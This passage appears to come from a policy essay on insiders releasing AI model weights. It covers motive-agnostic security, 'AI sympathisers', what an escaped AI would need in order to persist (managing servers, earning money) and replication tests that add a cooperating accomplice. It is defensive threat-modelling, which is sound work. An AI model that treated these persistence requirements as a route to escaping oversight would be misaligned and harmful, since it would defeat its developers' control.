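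### Whether motive matters to the defence

A security engineer could reasonably argue that classifying these actors makes little difference. A rule that two people must approve access to the weights stops a spy, a thief and an AI sympathiser alike. Only one of the five conditions for directed loss of control concerns motive, and if a model cannot persist, an attempt to release it will fail regardless of who makes it. Defences that don't depend on motive also spare a company from guessing what its employees believe, which it would probably do badly and unfairly.

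This is largely right about stolen weights but less convincing about insiders, because a company has to decide which attackers to plan for before it can judge how much security is enough. Motive also affects deterrence. A thief who wants to sell a model has to avoid arrest to benefit from the sale, whereas a sympathiser may be willing to go to prison once the copy is running.

Limiting a model's dangerous capabilities does less to prevent the release of a misaligned AI than to prevent an attack with a weapon. A developer can remove much of a model's knowledge of viruses without upsetting most customers, and an escaped AI with less of that knowledge would be less dangerous. But to keep itself running, an escaped AI would mainly need to manage servers, earn money, recover from mistakes and work for weeks without help. Companies are competing to sell those abilities, so they are unlikely to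 remove them.

AI companies could at least test models' ability to replicate with deliberate release in mind. The UK AI Security Institute's replication tests already instruct a model to carry out steps such as buying computing power. A company could add a tester who plays an accomplice, has a bank account and identity documents, and does whatever the model asks. If the model still could not keep itself running in a sealed test environment, the company would have evidence about the risk from both terrorists and sympathisers, without having to decide which of its teams is responsible for the problem.
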